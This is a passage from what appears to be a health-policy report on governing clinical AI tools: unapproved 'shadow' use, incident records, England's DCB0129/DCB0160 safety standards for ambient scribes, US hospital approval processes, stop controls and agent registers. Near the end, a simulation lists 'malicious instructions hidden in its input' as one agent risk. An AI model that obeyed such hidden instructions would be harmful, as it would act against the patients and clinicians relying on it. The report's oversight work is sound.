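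Physicians are also selective about which AI tools they use. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey at one US institution, 36 of 54 hospital physicians used AI in clinical work without the institution's endorsement. Of those 36, 28 used OpenEvidence, a tool made for medical questions, and only four used ChatGPT. If a hospital offers its staff a general chatbot, they may therefore keep using other tools.

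Many clinicians have no clear rule to follow on using AI. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,005 British GPs in January 2025 for *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* and found that a quarter used generative AI in their practice. Only 3% said their employer had prohibited it, 11% said their employer had encouraged it, and 95% had received no training from their employer. In Ontario, about a third of physicians in one survey wanted help finding and vetting AI products, according to IAPP's *Ontario's IPC covers potential risks, guardrails as AI meets health care*.

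The prevalence of unapproved use is much less certain. *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (Pungitore and Mosier, 2026) found that 43 of 44 respondents at an Arizona academic centre had used outside AI tools for work in the previous six months. At the time, the centre offered only one approved tool, for clinical documentation. But the survey went to about 2,000 people and only 2.2% completed it, so the respondents were probably unusually interested in AI. The result shows that outside tools were in use at the centre, but it can't be used to estimate how many clinicians used them.

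### A ban or an approved alternative?

The best evidence on bans comes from outside health care. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. Leaders at only one reported no unapproved use, which they credited to blocking AI tools early and comprehensively. This is some evidence that a ban can work, but those leaders may not have known what employees did on their own phones. Several other leaders worried that blocking would push use onto personal devices, where they could no longer see it or talk to staff about it.

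Many of the organisations preferred to supply an approved tool first and restrict the others later. One leader said that staff without tools will "find a way to get the tools". Supplying an approved tool reduced the use of unapproved ones but did not end it, because staff had already formed habits and some found the approved product less capable.

In Blease's survey, GPs whose employers had prohibited generative AI were more likely to use it than those whose employers had not. The survey doesn't establish that bans increase use. Only 35 GPs reported a ban, their employers may have introduced it because staff were already using AI, and GPs who use these tools may be more likely to know the rules about them.

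Duke's experience suggests that clinicians will take up an approved tool quickly if it is easy to reach. Scout opens inside the EHR, and staff can use it after a course of about 11 minutes. In the 29 days after its general release, 1,768 people used it for the first time. Like Stanford's SecureGPT, it gives staff a safe place to use patient information. Duke did not measure whether staff stopped using other tools, so it is unclear whether unapproved use fell. A hospital could find out by running the same anonymous survey before and after a launch.

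Rader and Brownstein (2026) argue in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that hospitals need the public's trust as well as speed. Their example is the English health service's Federated Data Platform, which its operators credit with about 110,000 additional patients treated in operating theatres. But roughly 60,000 patients withdrew their records over about four months in 2026, after press coverage of Palantir's role as the platform's contractor.

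On balance, hospitals should supply an approved tool first and reserve strict bans for uses that can do serious harm and that they can block. Meeting assistants are a good candidate for a ban, because they collect other people's information and hosts can use the meeting lobby to keep them out. A ban on looking up a rare disease in a medical search tool, with no patient details entered, would be hard to enforce and prevent little harm. For uses in between, such as drafting letters to patients, the approved tool has to be good enough that staff want to use it.

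### What an AI incident report should record

When staff use an approved tool, the hospital can investigate mistakes if it keeps the right records. Duke logs the prompt, the response, the sources cited and any feedback for every use of Scout. If someone finds a fault in a saved prompt, the team can look up who else used it.

Duke found one such fault in April 2026, while clinicians were testing a prompt for discharge summaries. The model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write about doses could spot the error. Duke told the model to copy medication information word for word and never calculate a dose, first in that prompt and later in the instructions for all of Scout. No faulty summary reached a patient's chart.

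Suppose a similar mistake got through at another hospital. A patient takes 25 mg tablets of metoprolol, a heart drug, two in the morning and one in the evening, 75 mg a day in total, but the AI-drafted discharge summary lists 100 mg. The table below shows what a useful incident report would contain.

| Field | What to record | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The tool, model, saved prompt and features in use, with the date and time | The hospital's chat tool, its model version and the shared discharge prompt, with web search on |
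| Input | The instruction and the data that the software received | The prompt and the patient's notes, including the correct dose |
| Action | What the software wrote, ordered or sent, and whether it took effect without approval | Drafted a summary with the wrong dose |
| Review | Who checked the output, what they could see and what they changed | The discharging doctor corrected a follow-up date and signed, without opening the medication list |
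| Effect | What reached the patient, any harm and who noticed | The patient took 100 mg for four days and felt dizzy before a pharmacist noticed |

The version field lets the hospital find other patients whose summaries came from the same prompt and model. The input field shows whether the model misread a correct dose or copied a wrong one. The review field matters because people usually conclude that the doctor should have been more careful, which would leave the same prompt running for everyone else. The effect field determines how urgently the hospital has to act. Staff should also report errors they catch before anyone is hurt, since these reveal the same faults.

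Clinicians will not fill in all of this by hand at the end of a shift, so the software should attach the version, input and action automatically when someone presses a button to report a problem. The clinician can then add the rest. Duke built a structured reporting form into Scout after finding that, as use grew, it could not sort problems quickly enough from informal messages. General safety reporting systems need a simpler change. Every form should include a question about whether AI was involved, with "don't know" as one of the answers.

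A report about an unapproved tool will have gaps. The Ontario hospital could describe what Otter did and whom it affected, but it had no logs and could not confirm what the company had kept. Copying and pasting creates a similar gap with approved tools, because the pasted text is no longer linked to the software that generated it. Putting the tool inside the EHR, as Duke and Stanford have done, makes it easier to label AI-generated text when it enters the chart.

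Fear of punishment also discourages reporting. In its new training, the Ontario hospital warns staff that they may face disciplinary action and personal fines of up to $200,000 for entering patient information into an unapproved tool. The VHA plans to penalise inappropriate use while also campaigning to encourage reporting. Some penalties are reasonable, but a nurse who notices that an unapproved tool has produced a dangerous answer has a strong reason to keep quiet if reporting it means admitting to using the tool. Hospitals should promise not to discipline staff who promptly report their own good-faith mistakes, and keep penalties for people who conceal mistakes or continue after a warning.

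## England's clinical safety standards and AI note-takers

England has had standards since 2009 for managing the kind of risk that the VHA had no formal way to track. But many clinicians started using ambient scribes before anyone had applied the standards to these tools.

England's two clinical safety standards are DCB0129, which applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160, which applies to the organisations that deploy their products (DCB stands for Data Coordination Board). NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the manufacturer assesses the risks first and that a hospital can ask for the results. The hospital then has to do its own assessment, because some risks depend on how the hospital works. For example, an AI note-taker may be safe in a clinic where doctors always enter allergies in a separate list, but dangerous in one where they don't.

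*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) describes both standards as legal requirements. But according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies need only "have regard to" them, which generally means considering them and having a good reason for any departure. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, in force since July 2025, and extended it in February 2026 so that it can cover IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards, but the current versions date from 2018.

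### What a hospital does under DCB0160

1. It appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety who leads the assessment. Senior management remains accountable for what the hospital deploys.
2. It keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients, with the causes and controls for each.
3. It scores each hazard by judging how likely and how severe the harm is, then reading a score from 1 to 5 off a grid.
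4. It writes a safety case, which argues from evidence that the software is safe enough for this use in this hospital.
5. It revisits the assessment when the software changes, when problems appear in use and when the hospital retires the product.

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry and spread to railways and the military, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. To complete one, a hospital has to show that it has understood the relevant risks and dealt with them, and showing that a product meets certain technical standards isn't enough. Liu and Liu's autonomy safety case applies the same idea to an agent's authority to act.

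### One hazard, from cause to remaining risk

Suppose a patient at a knee clinic mentions that amoxicillin once made her throat swell. The AI scribe drafts a good summary of her knee problem but leaves out the allergy, and the doctor approves the note. Six weeks later, another doctor checks the note, finds no allergy and prescribes amoxicillin for a chest infection.

The table below shows how a safety officer might log this hazard. The scores come from the grid in the clinical safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, but the likelihood ratings are illustrative.

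| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The scribe omits a drug allergy and the clinician approves the note |
| Causes | The software mishears the drug's name, the model treats the allergy as irrelevant to the visit, or the clinician reads the draft too quickly |
| Effect | A later prescriber relies on the note, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction |
| Severity | Major, because one patient could die |
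| Likelihood before controls | High ("not certain but very possible") |
| Score before controls | 4, unacceptable |
| Controls | The clinician must complete an allergy field before signing; the answer updates the coded allergy list that the prescribing software checks; staff compare a monthly sample of notes with what patients said |
| Likelihood after controls | Low |
| Remaining risk | 3, undesirable |
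| Review | The safety officer reopens the entry after any change to the model, the note template or the link to the record |

A score of 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical, so the hospital would have to explain why it can't do more. To lower the score to 2, it would need to show that the chance of harm was negligible. The doctor's review alone can't justify a 2, given how many errors physicians missed in Biro's simulation. The allergy field is a stronger control because the doctor has to answer the question regardless of what the scribe wrote.

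On the grid, a hazard of major severity scores 3 whether its likelihood is medium or low, so a hospital could cut the risk considerably without changing the score.

It also describes likelihood in words, which can be misleading for software that clinicians use all day. Suppose a hospital trust uses a scribe in 200,000 consultations a year, patients mention a new allergy in 2% of them, and the scribe omits 1% of those allergies. That would be 40 omissions a year, and if doctors missed two-thirds of them, as they did with errors in that simulation, about 27 faulty notes would enter patients' records. That rate, one in about 7,400 consultations, sounds negligible even though it would produce a faulty note about every two weeks. Safety officers should record the expected number of events per year next to the score.

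### How scribes got ahead of the checks

In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England told organisations to assign a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and assess data protection risks, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). At the same time, the UK government was promoting the tools, saying they could shorten appointments and let emergency departments see more people.

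By June, NHS England was warning that scribes failing to meet its standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote that many vendors approaching the NHS had not met basic governance standards. Trusts, GP practices or individual clinicians would be liable for using such products, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025).

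Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that the warning showed how many clinicians did not know their legal obligations. A doctor who downloads an AI scribe to finish work on time is unlikely to have heard of DCB0160, so threatening them with liability is a poor substitute for having someone at the trust check the product.

NHS England then made it easier to find a suitable product by launching a registry in January 2026, which listed 19 suppliers at first and 30 by July. To join, suppliers originally needed a basic medical device registration, a current assessment against the NHS's technology criteria, and evidence of benefit in the NHS (NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*).

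The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* states that trusts remain responsible for all assurance and decisions. The registry saves a trust from chasing each supplier for documents, but the trust still has to read them and do its own DCB0160 assessment. Version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* limits pilots to four months and says organisations must not use them to bypass compliance. It also describes example safety templates as still in development. NHS England should publish them soon, since small organisations would benefit most.

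### When a scribe is a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, settled much of this question on 29 July 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the answer depends on the product's intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. The table summarises some of the MHRA's examples.

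| What the scribe does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Puts information from the consultation into medication lists or order sets for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the consultation and the patient's record | No |
| Suggests diagnoses, follow-up or treatment | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
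| Decides which tests the patient needs and orders them without confirmation | Yes |

A scribe can therefore draft some orders and referrals without counting as a medical device. If a doctor says "let's check your kidney function" and the software prepares that order for approval, it is probably only organising what the doctor said. If it proposes a kidney test that nobody mentioned, it is making a recommendation and would count as a device. The same reasoning should apply to referral letters, depending on whether the doctor asked for them.

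This boundary doesn't follow Liu and Liu's autonomy scale. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis is at A1 and is a device, while one that drafts a doctor's spoken order is at A2 but probably isn't a device. The MHRA's approach makes sense for judging whether software influences a medical decision. But a wrongly drafted order can harm a patient even if the software gave no medical opinion, so a hospital shouldn't treat a product as low-risk just because it falls outside device law.

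Software that counts as a medical device doesn't always have to be certified by an outside body. Products that allow direct diagnosis generally fall into Class IIa, which requires certification by an approved body, but most other software falls into Class I, which doesn't. The MHRA gives an example of an agent that orders tests but doesn't say which class that agent belongs to.

The July guidance reversed NHS England's earlier position. In June 2025, NHS England had said that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I status, according to SSLMCs, which represents GPs. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that a summary involves judgements about what matters, and that similar products may now face different rules depending on how companies market them. The RCP also expects clinicians and trusts to bear more of the responsibility for errors. In *Ambient voice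 technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomes the clarity.

The RCP is right about summaries, since the scribe in the allergy example caused harm by wrongly treating information as irrelevant. But Class I status never required an outside body to test for such errors, so patients have probably lost less protection than the objection suggests. DCB0129 still applies to manufacturers whether or not the product is a device. The greater loss is the legal duty to monitor products after sale, which applies to device manufacturers but not to manufacturers of scribes that fall outside device law.

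Even before the change, the regulator, the MHRA, was receiving little information. Its Yellow Card scheme received only five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May, according to Patient Safety Learning. They concerned incorrect information, patients' consent and failures to save files. Experts had expected more and thought that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it.

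Hospitals may also find the official advice confusing. NHS England says version 3 of its guidance aligns with the MHRA's, but in one box it still says that summarising with generative AI would probably make a product a medical device. Until NHS England corrects this, hospitals should follow the MHRA's examples.

### How many organisations have done the work

For AI scribes that medical device law doesn't cover, the hospital's own DCB0160 assessment is now one of the main safeguards, and most hospitals have a poor record of doing these assessments. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital tools. Where organisations supplied the data, 17.3% of deployments had safety case reports under both standards and 70.1% had neither. The typical hospital trust had both reports for about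 a quarter of its tools.

The study's headline figure of more than 10,000 tools without any documents is an extrapolation. Organisations reported 5,982, and much of that software may be old and reliable. The study doesn't separate scribes or other AI from the rest, and it leaves out GP practices. It may also understate the problem, because some trusts counted very few of their systems. One included only its "five core EPR systems" (its main electronic patient records).

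One trust explained that it did not ask suppliers for DCB0129 documents when buying software, and another that it had started its clinical safety process only in 2022. Nobody monitors compliance centrally, so neither trust had much reason to change. Full compliance is possible, though, as thirteen organisations reported having both documents for every tool, including one trust with 50 tools.

A safety document may also be of little use. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the documents' quality, but they describe safety cases that are lightly edited templates, were taken from another organisation without being adapted, or miss later changes to the software. A lot depends on the safety officer, who typically qualifies after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online and self-directed. NHS England says thousands of officers have trained, but the study did not count how many organisations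 have one or measure how much time those officers get for the job.

Other evidence suggests that capacity is a problem. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, looked at electronic prescribing software, a much older technology than AI note-takers. It reported in *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* that many trusts lack the resources, skills or support to assess the software's risks properly. Those trusts are unlikely to do better with AI note-takers, whose output varies from one consultation to the next.

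### What the NHS has tested

The main NHS evaluation of scribes so far is *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by GOSH DRIVE, the innovation unit at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It tested a scribe made by Tortus in settings that included general practice, mental health, an emergency department and the London Ambulance Service. At five core sites, observers timed clinicians' activities before they had the scribe and while they used it. The team also surveyed patients and clinicians and measured clinicians' workload.

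NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) puts the possible saving at up to two or three minutes per consultation. That would be valuable in a busy clinic, but "up to" describes the best case. A before-and-after comparison of the same services also can't rule out other causes, such as clinicians working differently because someone was timing them.

There is less evidence on the safety of AI note-takers than on the time they save, so HSSIB has opened an investigation into their use in hospitals. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* notes that national literature and rollout work have focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. HSSIB plans to report in summer 2027, by which time many more hospitals will have bought the products.

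Tortus could switch new features on or off at each site, and it left them off throughout the evaluation so that the product stayed the same. Trusts could use the same control in routine care to hold back an update until their safety officer has reviewed it.

### Where the reforms stand

NHS England is reviewing both standards. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 and a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. All the focus groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory. Participants also asked for stronger compliance checks, requirements that vary with risk, and better coverage of AI and monitoring after launch. HTN reports that NHS England used the consultation to ask whether the standards should continue to apply to medical devices, which already have their own rules. NHS England has promised a report on the responses and a plan for revision, and the 2018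 versions remain active in the meantime.

The MHRA is working on device law. In September 2025 it set up an expert commission on regulating AI in health care. The commission's call for evidence received 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). On 10 September 2026 the commission recommended staged rollouts, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). The recommendations are advisory, so the rules have not changed yet.

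### Can a safety case keep up with the software?

The case for rewriting the standards is partly that software now changes faster. NHS England notes that manufacturers used to design, build and deliver a system in a single sequence, but now release small changes continuously. On this view, safety cases and yearly reviews both go out of date quickly. NHS England also says the current standards do not adequately address the new kinds of risk that AI brings.

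A defender of the standards could reply that they already deal with change. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage risks after changes and incidents, and DCB0160 requires hospitals to reassess a product after an update. If a hospital doesn't review its safety case for two years, it has failed to follow the standard, and a new standard wouldn't make it more diligent.

The reply is right about what the standards require but underestimates the work. The median trust in Oskrochi's study had 49 tools. If each had four significant updates a year, the safety officer would have to do almost four reassessments a week, as well as assess new tools. A trust could manage this only if most reassessments were quick, but a hospital can rarely tell from a vendor's release notes whether a new model is more likely to omit allergies.

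It also assumes that someone tells the safety officer about the change. As with Hyperscribe, the underlying model may change without notice, and a clinician can change what a scribe does by editing its template. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, partly addresses this. It tells boards to set up a process for reviewing new functions that might alter a product's regulatory status, and asks for contracts that let them monitor performance and manage changes, including vendor updates to the AI model.

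The revised standards should keep the safety case and specify what triggers a review. For each serious hazard, the manufacturer could rerun a test on every new version, much as Canvas does before releasing Hyperscribe. The test for the allergy hazard could use 300 recorded consultations in which a patient mentions an allergy. If the scribe noted the allergy in all 300, the omission rate on similar consultations would probably be below 1%. If it missed any, the hospital would reopen the allergy hazard's entry in the log and keep using the old version while the safety officer investigated. Most updates would then need only a few minutes of a safety officer's time.

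Hospitals could also share the work. Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for trusts to exchange assessments and warn each other about incidents. Each trust would still have to consider its own prescribing system and staff, but it could learn from another trust that a new version of the scribe they both use had started leaving out allergies.

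## US hospital approval teams, agent registers and Joint Commission certification

American hospitals, unlike English ones, have no single standard for assessing new software, though many English hospitals don't follow theirs. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI tools. Each health system therefore decides for itself who may approve an agent, how quickly and on what evidence.

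### Who says yes

Intermountain Health runs 33 hospitals and more than 400 clinics from Salt Lake City. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee instead of creating a separate AI committee, according to *Avoiding Missteps*, an American Hospital Association report on a leaders' conference. Cross-functional groups called PULSE teams rank the proposals in their own areas, look for risks, settle legal and compliance questions, and carry out the projects they approve. They aim to get from an idea to a go/no-go decision in 30 days.

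CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, has a central committee that reviews proposed uses of AI and has rejected 17 so far. Its 25 members come from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. CommonSpirit dropped an ambient scribe during contract negotiations because the vendor couldn't meet its requirements on the use of patient data.

WellSpan Health has nine hospitals, mostly in rural areas and small communities. It develops tools with outside partners and uses clear go/no-go criteria to decide which to deploy. It began five years ago with one imaging tool and now has 21 AI tools. The AHA doesn't list the criteria, but such criteria are most useful if the hospital sets them before the pilot. Utah's prescription pilot began without a pass mark.

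Intermountain's 30 days are a target, and AHA doesn't report how long the teams actually take or how often they refuse. A quick review also can't find faults that appear only in use. One of Intermountain's summarisation tools read a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient", a mistake that reviewers would be unlikely to test for. Teams that approve a tool should therefore set a date to review its real output and decide again.

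### A central committee or teams in departments?

Departments can usually decide faster than a central committee. A two-hour meeting of 25 senior staff takes 50 hours of their time, and a committee that met monthly and dealt with three proposals each time would decide 36 a year. Central review can handle more with enough staff. Mayo Clinic's executive-led process reviewed more than 100 clinical AI applications in one year, according to Mayo Clinic Platform.

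A team of pharmacists will know which drug lists are out of date, while a central committee can bring in security specialists, lawyers and ethicists that few departments could afford. The committee can also keep decisions consistent more easily, because it can notice when two departments are buying almost the same agent, or when one has accepted contract terms on patient data that another refused.

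A more serious weakness in Intermountain's approach is that the same teams evaluate, approve and carry out projects. Joyce and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the people who oversee a deployment are not the ones who run it. A team that has spent months launching an agent will be reluctant to switch it off. The board committees provide some independent oversight, but their members are unlikely to notice a problem in daily work before the team does.

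Bryan Health, a health system in Nebraska, combines the two approaches. A central workgroup decides whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, five groups each complete a 12-question assessment, covering clinical use, IT and security, legal and compliance issues, quality, and data analytics. The workgroup combines their answers into one risk profile for the people who will implement the tool. University Hospitals in Cleveland is similarly creating tiers of approval so that lower-risk uses can move quickly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that participants at a health systems summit also favoured central governance with local flexibility.

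This mixed approach is probably best for agents. Departments can approve tools that only provide information, and agents whose actions are easy to reverse. A central committee should decide on any agent that will take clinical action without case-by-case authorisation or write to several departments' systems. Stanford already sorts proposals by risk in a similar way. The hospital needs one list of everything it has approved, whether the decision was made by a department or the committee.

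### What hospitals still refuse

Most of the health systems that have publicly described their limits do not let AI take clinical action. Becker's Hospital Review asked several leaders about these limits for *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026). At UCHealth in Colorado, AI can recommend treatment and prepare orders, but a clinician has to accept them, and UCHealth's administrative agents have no access to ordering. Richard Zane, its chief medical and innovation officer, said this limit is set by regulation, liability and culture, "not by what the models can already do".

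Others gave different reasons:

- Yale New Haven Health requires human review for all clinical decision and diagnostic tools. Its chief digital health officer, Lee Schwamm, sees the most promise in agents that deliver care to patients, but considers unsettled liability and harm from unanticipated actions major barriers.
- Hoag, a two-hospital network in California, had not deployed any agents by April 2026. Its chief digital officer, Kathy Azeez-Narain, said that the oversight they would need doesn't broadly exist yet.
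- Christ Hospital Health Network in Cincinnati wants a self-sustaining audit process, a method for setting priorities and a trained workforce first. Its chief information officer, Joy Oh, said that health systems have historically underinvested in all three.
- Mayo Clinic bars complex AI tools from influencing urgent or critical decisions unless a qualified clinician reviews the output and makes the decision.

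*The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Mass General Brigham in Boston and Reid Health in Indiana also still refuse some uses. Both have become more selective in general. Mass General Brigham monitors how a tool performs in practice before extending it across the system (*How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*, MedCity News). Reid Health now begins with the operational need. Its chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, said in *AI regrets?* (Becker's Hospital Review) that "a promising tool is not a good enough reason to start".

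Hoag and Christ Hospital give the strongest reasons, because they name things a hospital can build and then check. Liability is also a legitimate concern, but a clinician's approval mostly determines who is responsible for an error. It is much less reliable at preventing errors, given how many faulty drafts physicians approved in Biro's simulation.

Refusal also has drawbacks. Beacon Health System in Indiana let an agent order home screening tests for colon cancer for every patient who met set criteria, which is A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Fiddler AI's *AI Governance Isn't Optional in Healthcare* reports that the agent ordered 7,000 tests and patients returned about 40% of them, leading to 250 additional colonoscopies. One patient had an early positive result and successful surgery. Under UCHealth's rule, a clinician would have had to accept all 7,000 orders. Screening suits delegation because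 the criteria are explicit and an unnecessary test kit does little harm. But the clinic still has to provide the colonoscopies, so it should check its capacity before the agent orders the tests.

### 100,000 appointments in three weeks

Beacon also used an agent when it acquired four hospitals and had two weeks to enter 100,000 existing appointments into its own system. The agent took three weeks, and Beacon would otherwise have hired 40 contractors to do the job. These figures come from Fiddler AI's summary of its interview with Beacon's chief information officer, Stacey Johnston. Fiddler sells software for monitoring AI, and Beacon has not published error rates or described how it checked the appointments, so the figures are best treated as an illustration.

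Suppose Beacon had asked staff to check every appointment, at 30 seconds each:

**100,000 appointments × 30 seconds = 3,000,000 seconds, or about 833 hours**

Over 21 days, that is 40 hours of checking a day, or five people working eight-hour shifts without a day off. Each would check 960 appointments per shift.

Staff could have reviewed all of the agent's work here. The review would have taken 833 hours, about a quarter of the 3,200 hours the 40 contractors would have spent doing the job by hand if they had worked full time for the original two weeks. But few people could stay attentive through 960 nearly identical checks, so the reviewers would still have missed errors.

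Ongoing review is harder to staff. WellSpan's agent ANNA handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, and the American Hospital Association reports that a person reviews every interaction before WellSpan gives the agent more autonomy. If each review took two minutes, 140,000 calls would take about 4,700 hours a month, or 29 full-time staff. WellSpan may have that many reviewers, or its reviewers may spend only seconds on each call. Hospitals that promise to review every interaction should also publish how long reviewers spend on each one.

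### What can replace full review

Joyce and colleagues accept that people need not review every action an agent takes if strict risk thresholds trigger human intervention. Yale New Haven follows this approach. It tests agents extensively with human review, then lets those that exceed set benchmarks act alone, with periodic audits. UCHealth starts agents in something like shadow mode and gives them autonomy once they prove accurate.

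For Beacon's appointments, a hospital could replace full review with four controls.

Under limits set in advance, the agent could enter an appointment only if the patient's name and date of birth, the clinician and the time matched in both systems. It could not cancel appointments or contact patients. Software without AI could check these details and confirm that the old and new totals agreed.

Anything that fails a check would go into an exception queue for a person to handle. So would appointments for chemotherapy or dialysis, because a missed visit could seriously harm the patient.

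**Random sampling.** Staff also check some of the appointments that passed, because the rules themselves may be wrong.

The agent has a **stop control**, and one named person has the authority to use it and knows how. A deputy covers nights, weekends and holidays.

The table below compares the work, with invented rates for the queue and the sample.

| Method | Appointments checked | Time for each | Total |
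|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 100,000 | 30 seconds | 833 hours |
| Exception queue (2%) | 2,000 | 5 minutes | 167 hours |
| Random sample (1%) | 1,000 | 2 minutes | 33 hours |

The queue and the sample together take 200 hours, less than a quarter of the time for full review, and staff can spend longer on each case. But the saving depends on the number of exceptions. If 10% of appointments went into the queue, staff would need 833 hours for the queue alone. Managers would then be tempted to loosen the rules, so the hospital should run a short trial to estimate the exception rate and staff the queue accordingly.

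Sampling can also miss errors. By the calculation used for Utah's renewals, even if a sample of 1,000 appointments contained no errors, about 300 of the 100,000 could still be wrong. That may be acceptable for routine check-ups, which staff can rebook, but not for chemotherapy.

The owner also has to be able to act quickly. At Beacon, the agent entered one appointment every 18 seconds, or about 200 an hour. If it started making mistakes at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the owner saw the warning at 8 a.m. on Monday, it would have made about 12,300 entries by then. The agent should therefore pause automatically after an unusual event, such as a jump in the exception rate from 2% to 5% within an hour, and stay paused until the owner restarts it.

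Stopping the agent doesn't correct the errors it has already made. The hospital needs a log of every entry so that it can reverse the faulty ones, and staff who know how to do the work by hand. An owner who has no substitute workflow will hesitate to stop the agent. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing one before launch, so that taking a tool offline doesn't disrupt care.

### The agent register

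An owner can stop only the agents that the hospital knows about. An agent register lists each agent with its owner, purpose, permissions and review date. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, build a five-part framework around such a register, which they call Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM):

1. The register gives every agent its own digital identity, an accountable owner and a defined scope of practice.
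2. A coordination layer settles conflicts between agents. For example, an agent planning discharges cannot override one that has raised an unresolved medication risk.
3. A data layer restricts each agent to the patient information it needs and limits how long it keeps it.
4. A control layer checks each action against written policy, blocks or escalates those that break it, and can shut an agent down.
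5. A lifecycle layer gives each agent an expiry date, manages changes and retires agents that the hospital no longer needs.

The table below shows what a clinic might record for the methotrexate agent from the start of this report. The fields draw on Prakash and colleagues and on the inventories that Joyce and colleagues describe, but the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Order overdue routine blood tests for adults on methotrexate |
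| Owners | The lead rheumatology nurse for clinical use, with a deputy; a named IT analyst for the software |
| Identity | Its own account, never a doctor's login |
| Permissions | Read medication lists and test results; place one type of laboratory order |
| Version | Model, instructions and date of the last test |
| Limits | 60 orders a day, with an automatic pause above that |
| Who can stop it | Either owner, the deputy or the on-call IT manager |
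| Expiry | Access ends on 31 March unless the clinical owner renews it |
| Fallback | Nurses work through a weekly list of overdue tests |

With an expiry date, an agent loses its access unless somebody can explain why it still needs it, so an abandoned agent does not keep its access just because nobody remembered to remove it. An expiry date on calendar invitations could also have kept Otter out of the Ontario hospital's rounds.

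If the methotrexate agent's access expired on 31 March and nobody noticed, patients would stop getting their blood tests. The software should warn both owners several weeks ahead, and the fallback should start on the day access ends. Before renewing access, the owner should check recent errors, any new permissions and whether anyone still uses the output.

Bruce (2026) reports in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* that health systems are dropping AI tools that patients ignored or that new features from the EHR company Epic made redundant, including Baptist Health's virtual navigator and Renown's AI cameras for detecting falls. When a hospital retires an agent, it has to cancel the contract, revoke the agent's credentials, remove its connections to other systems, save its logs for later investigations and tell staff who now does the work. In UALM, retiring an agent automatically revokes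 its credentials and preserves its records.

### What the simulation can and can't show

Prakash and colleagues report that UALM cut incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance in a computer simulation of three invented organisations. The organisations have 150, 400 and 800 beds, start with 4, 10 and 22 agents respectively, and add more each month for six months. The simulation also compares UALM with a register alone and with a simplified version of a general AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST.

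Every month, each simulated agent can develop seven kinds of problem. It has a base chance of 8% of drifting outside its approved scope and 5% of losing its owner. The other problems are excessive access to patient data, duplication, loss of vendor support, conflict with another agent, and malicious instructions hidden in its input. Together, the base rates add up to about one problem per agent every three months. Prakash and colleagues chose these rates themselves because no real data exist.

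They also assumed that UALM, once fully running, detects 78% to 92% of problems, while the general framework detects 25% to 50%. They assumed that the register alone is good at finding duplicates and agents without owners but catches little else, and that without governance no problems are detected.

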